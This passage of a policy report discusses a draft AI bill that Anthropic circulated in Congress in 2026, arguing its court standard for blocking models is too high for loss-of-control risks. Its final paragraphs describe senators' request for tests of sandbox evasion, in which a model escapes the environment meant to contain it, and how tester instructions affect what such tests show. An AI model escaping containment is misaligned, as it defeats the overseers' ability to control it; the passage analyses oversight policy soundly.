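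On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

Probably none of the 2026 incidents could have met that test. The government might struggle to meet it even with a much more dangerous model, because experiments can show only the components of loss of control, and a judge could reasonably doubt that the complete event was imminent. A court is a sensible check on officials who might block a product for political reasons. But for loss of control, it would be more useful to have a lower standard for temporary measures, such as a short-term order to keep a model off the internet while testers examine it.

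Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than legislation already before Congress. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. By early December Amodei had published a second essay on pacing AI development, with a five-part plan for what legislation should include (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*).

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, made the request most closely related to the year's events. In a letter that CyberScoop reported on 14 October, they asked for tests of sandbox evasion, a model's ability to escape the closed environment meant to contain it. The letter has no legal force, and a company could ignore the result of such a test.

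The testers' instructions would also matter, because ordering the model to escape measures only its skill, while forbidding it to leave shows how often it leaves anyway. The mandate Lutnick gave the center covers cybersecurity, so it could run both tests without a new law.
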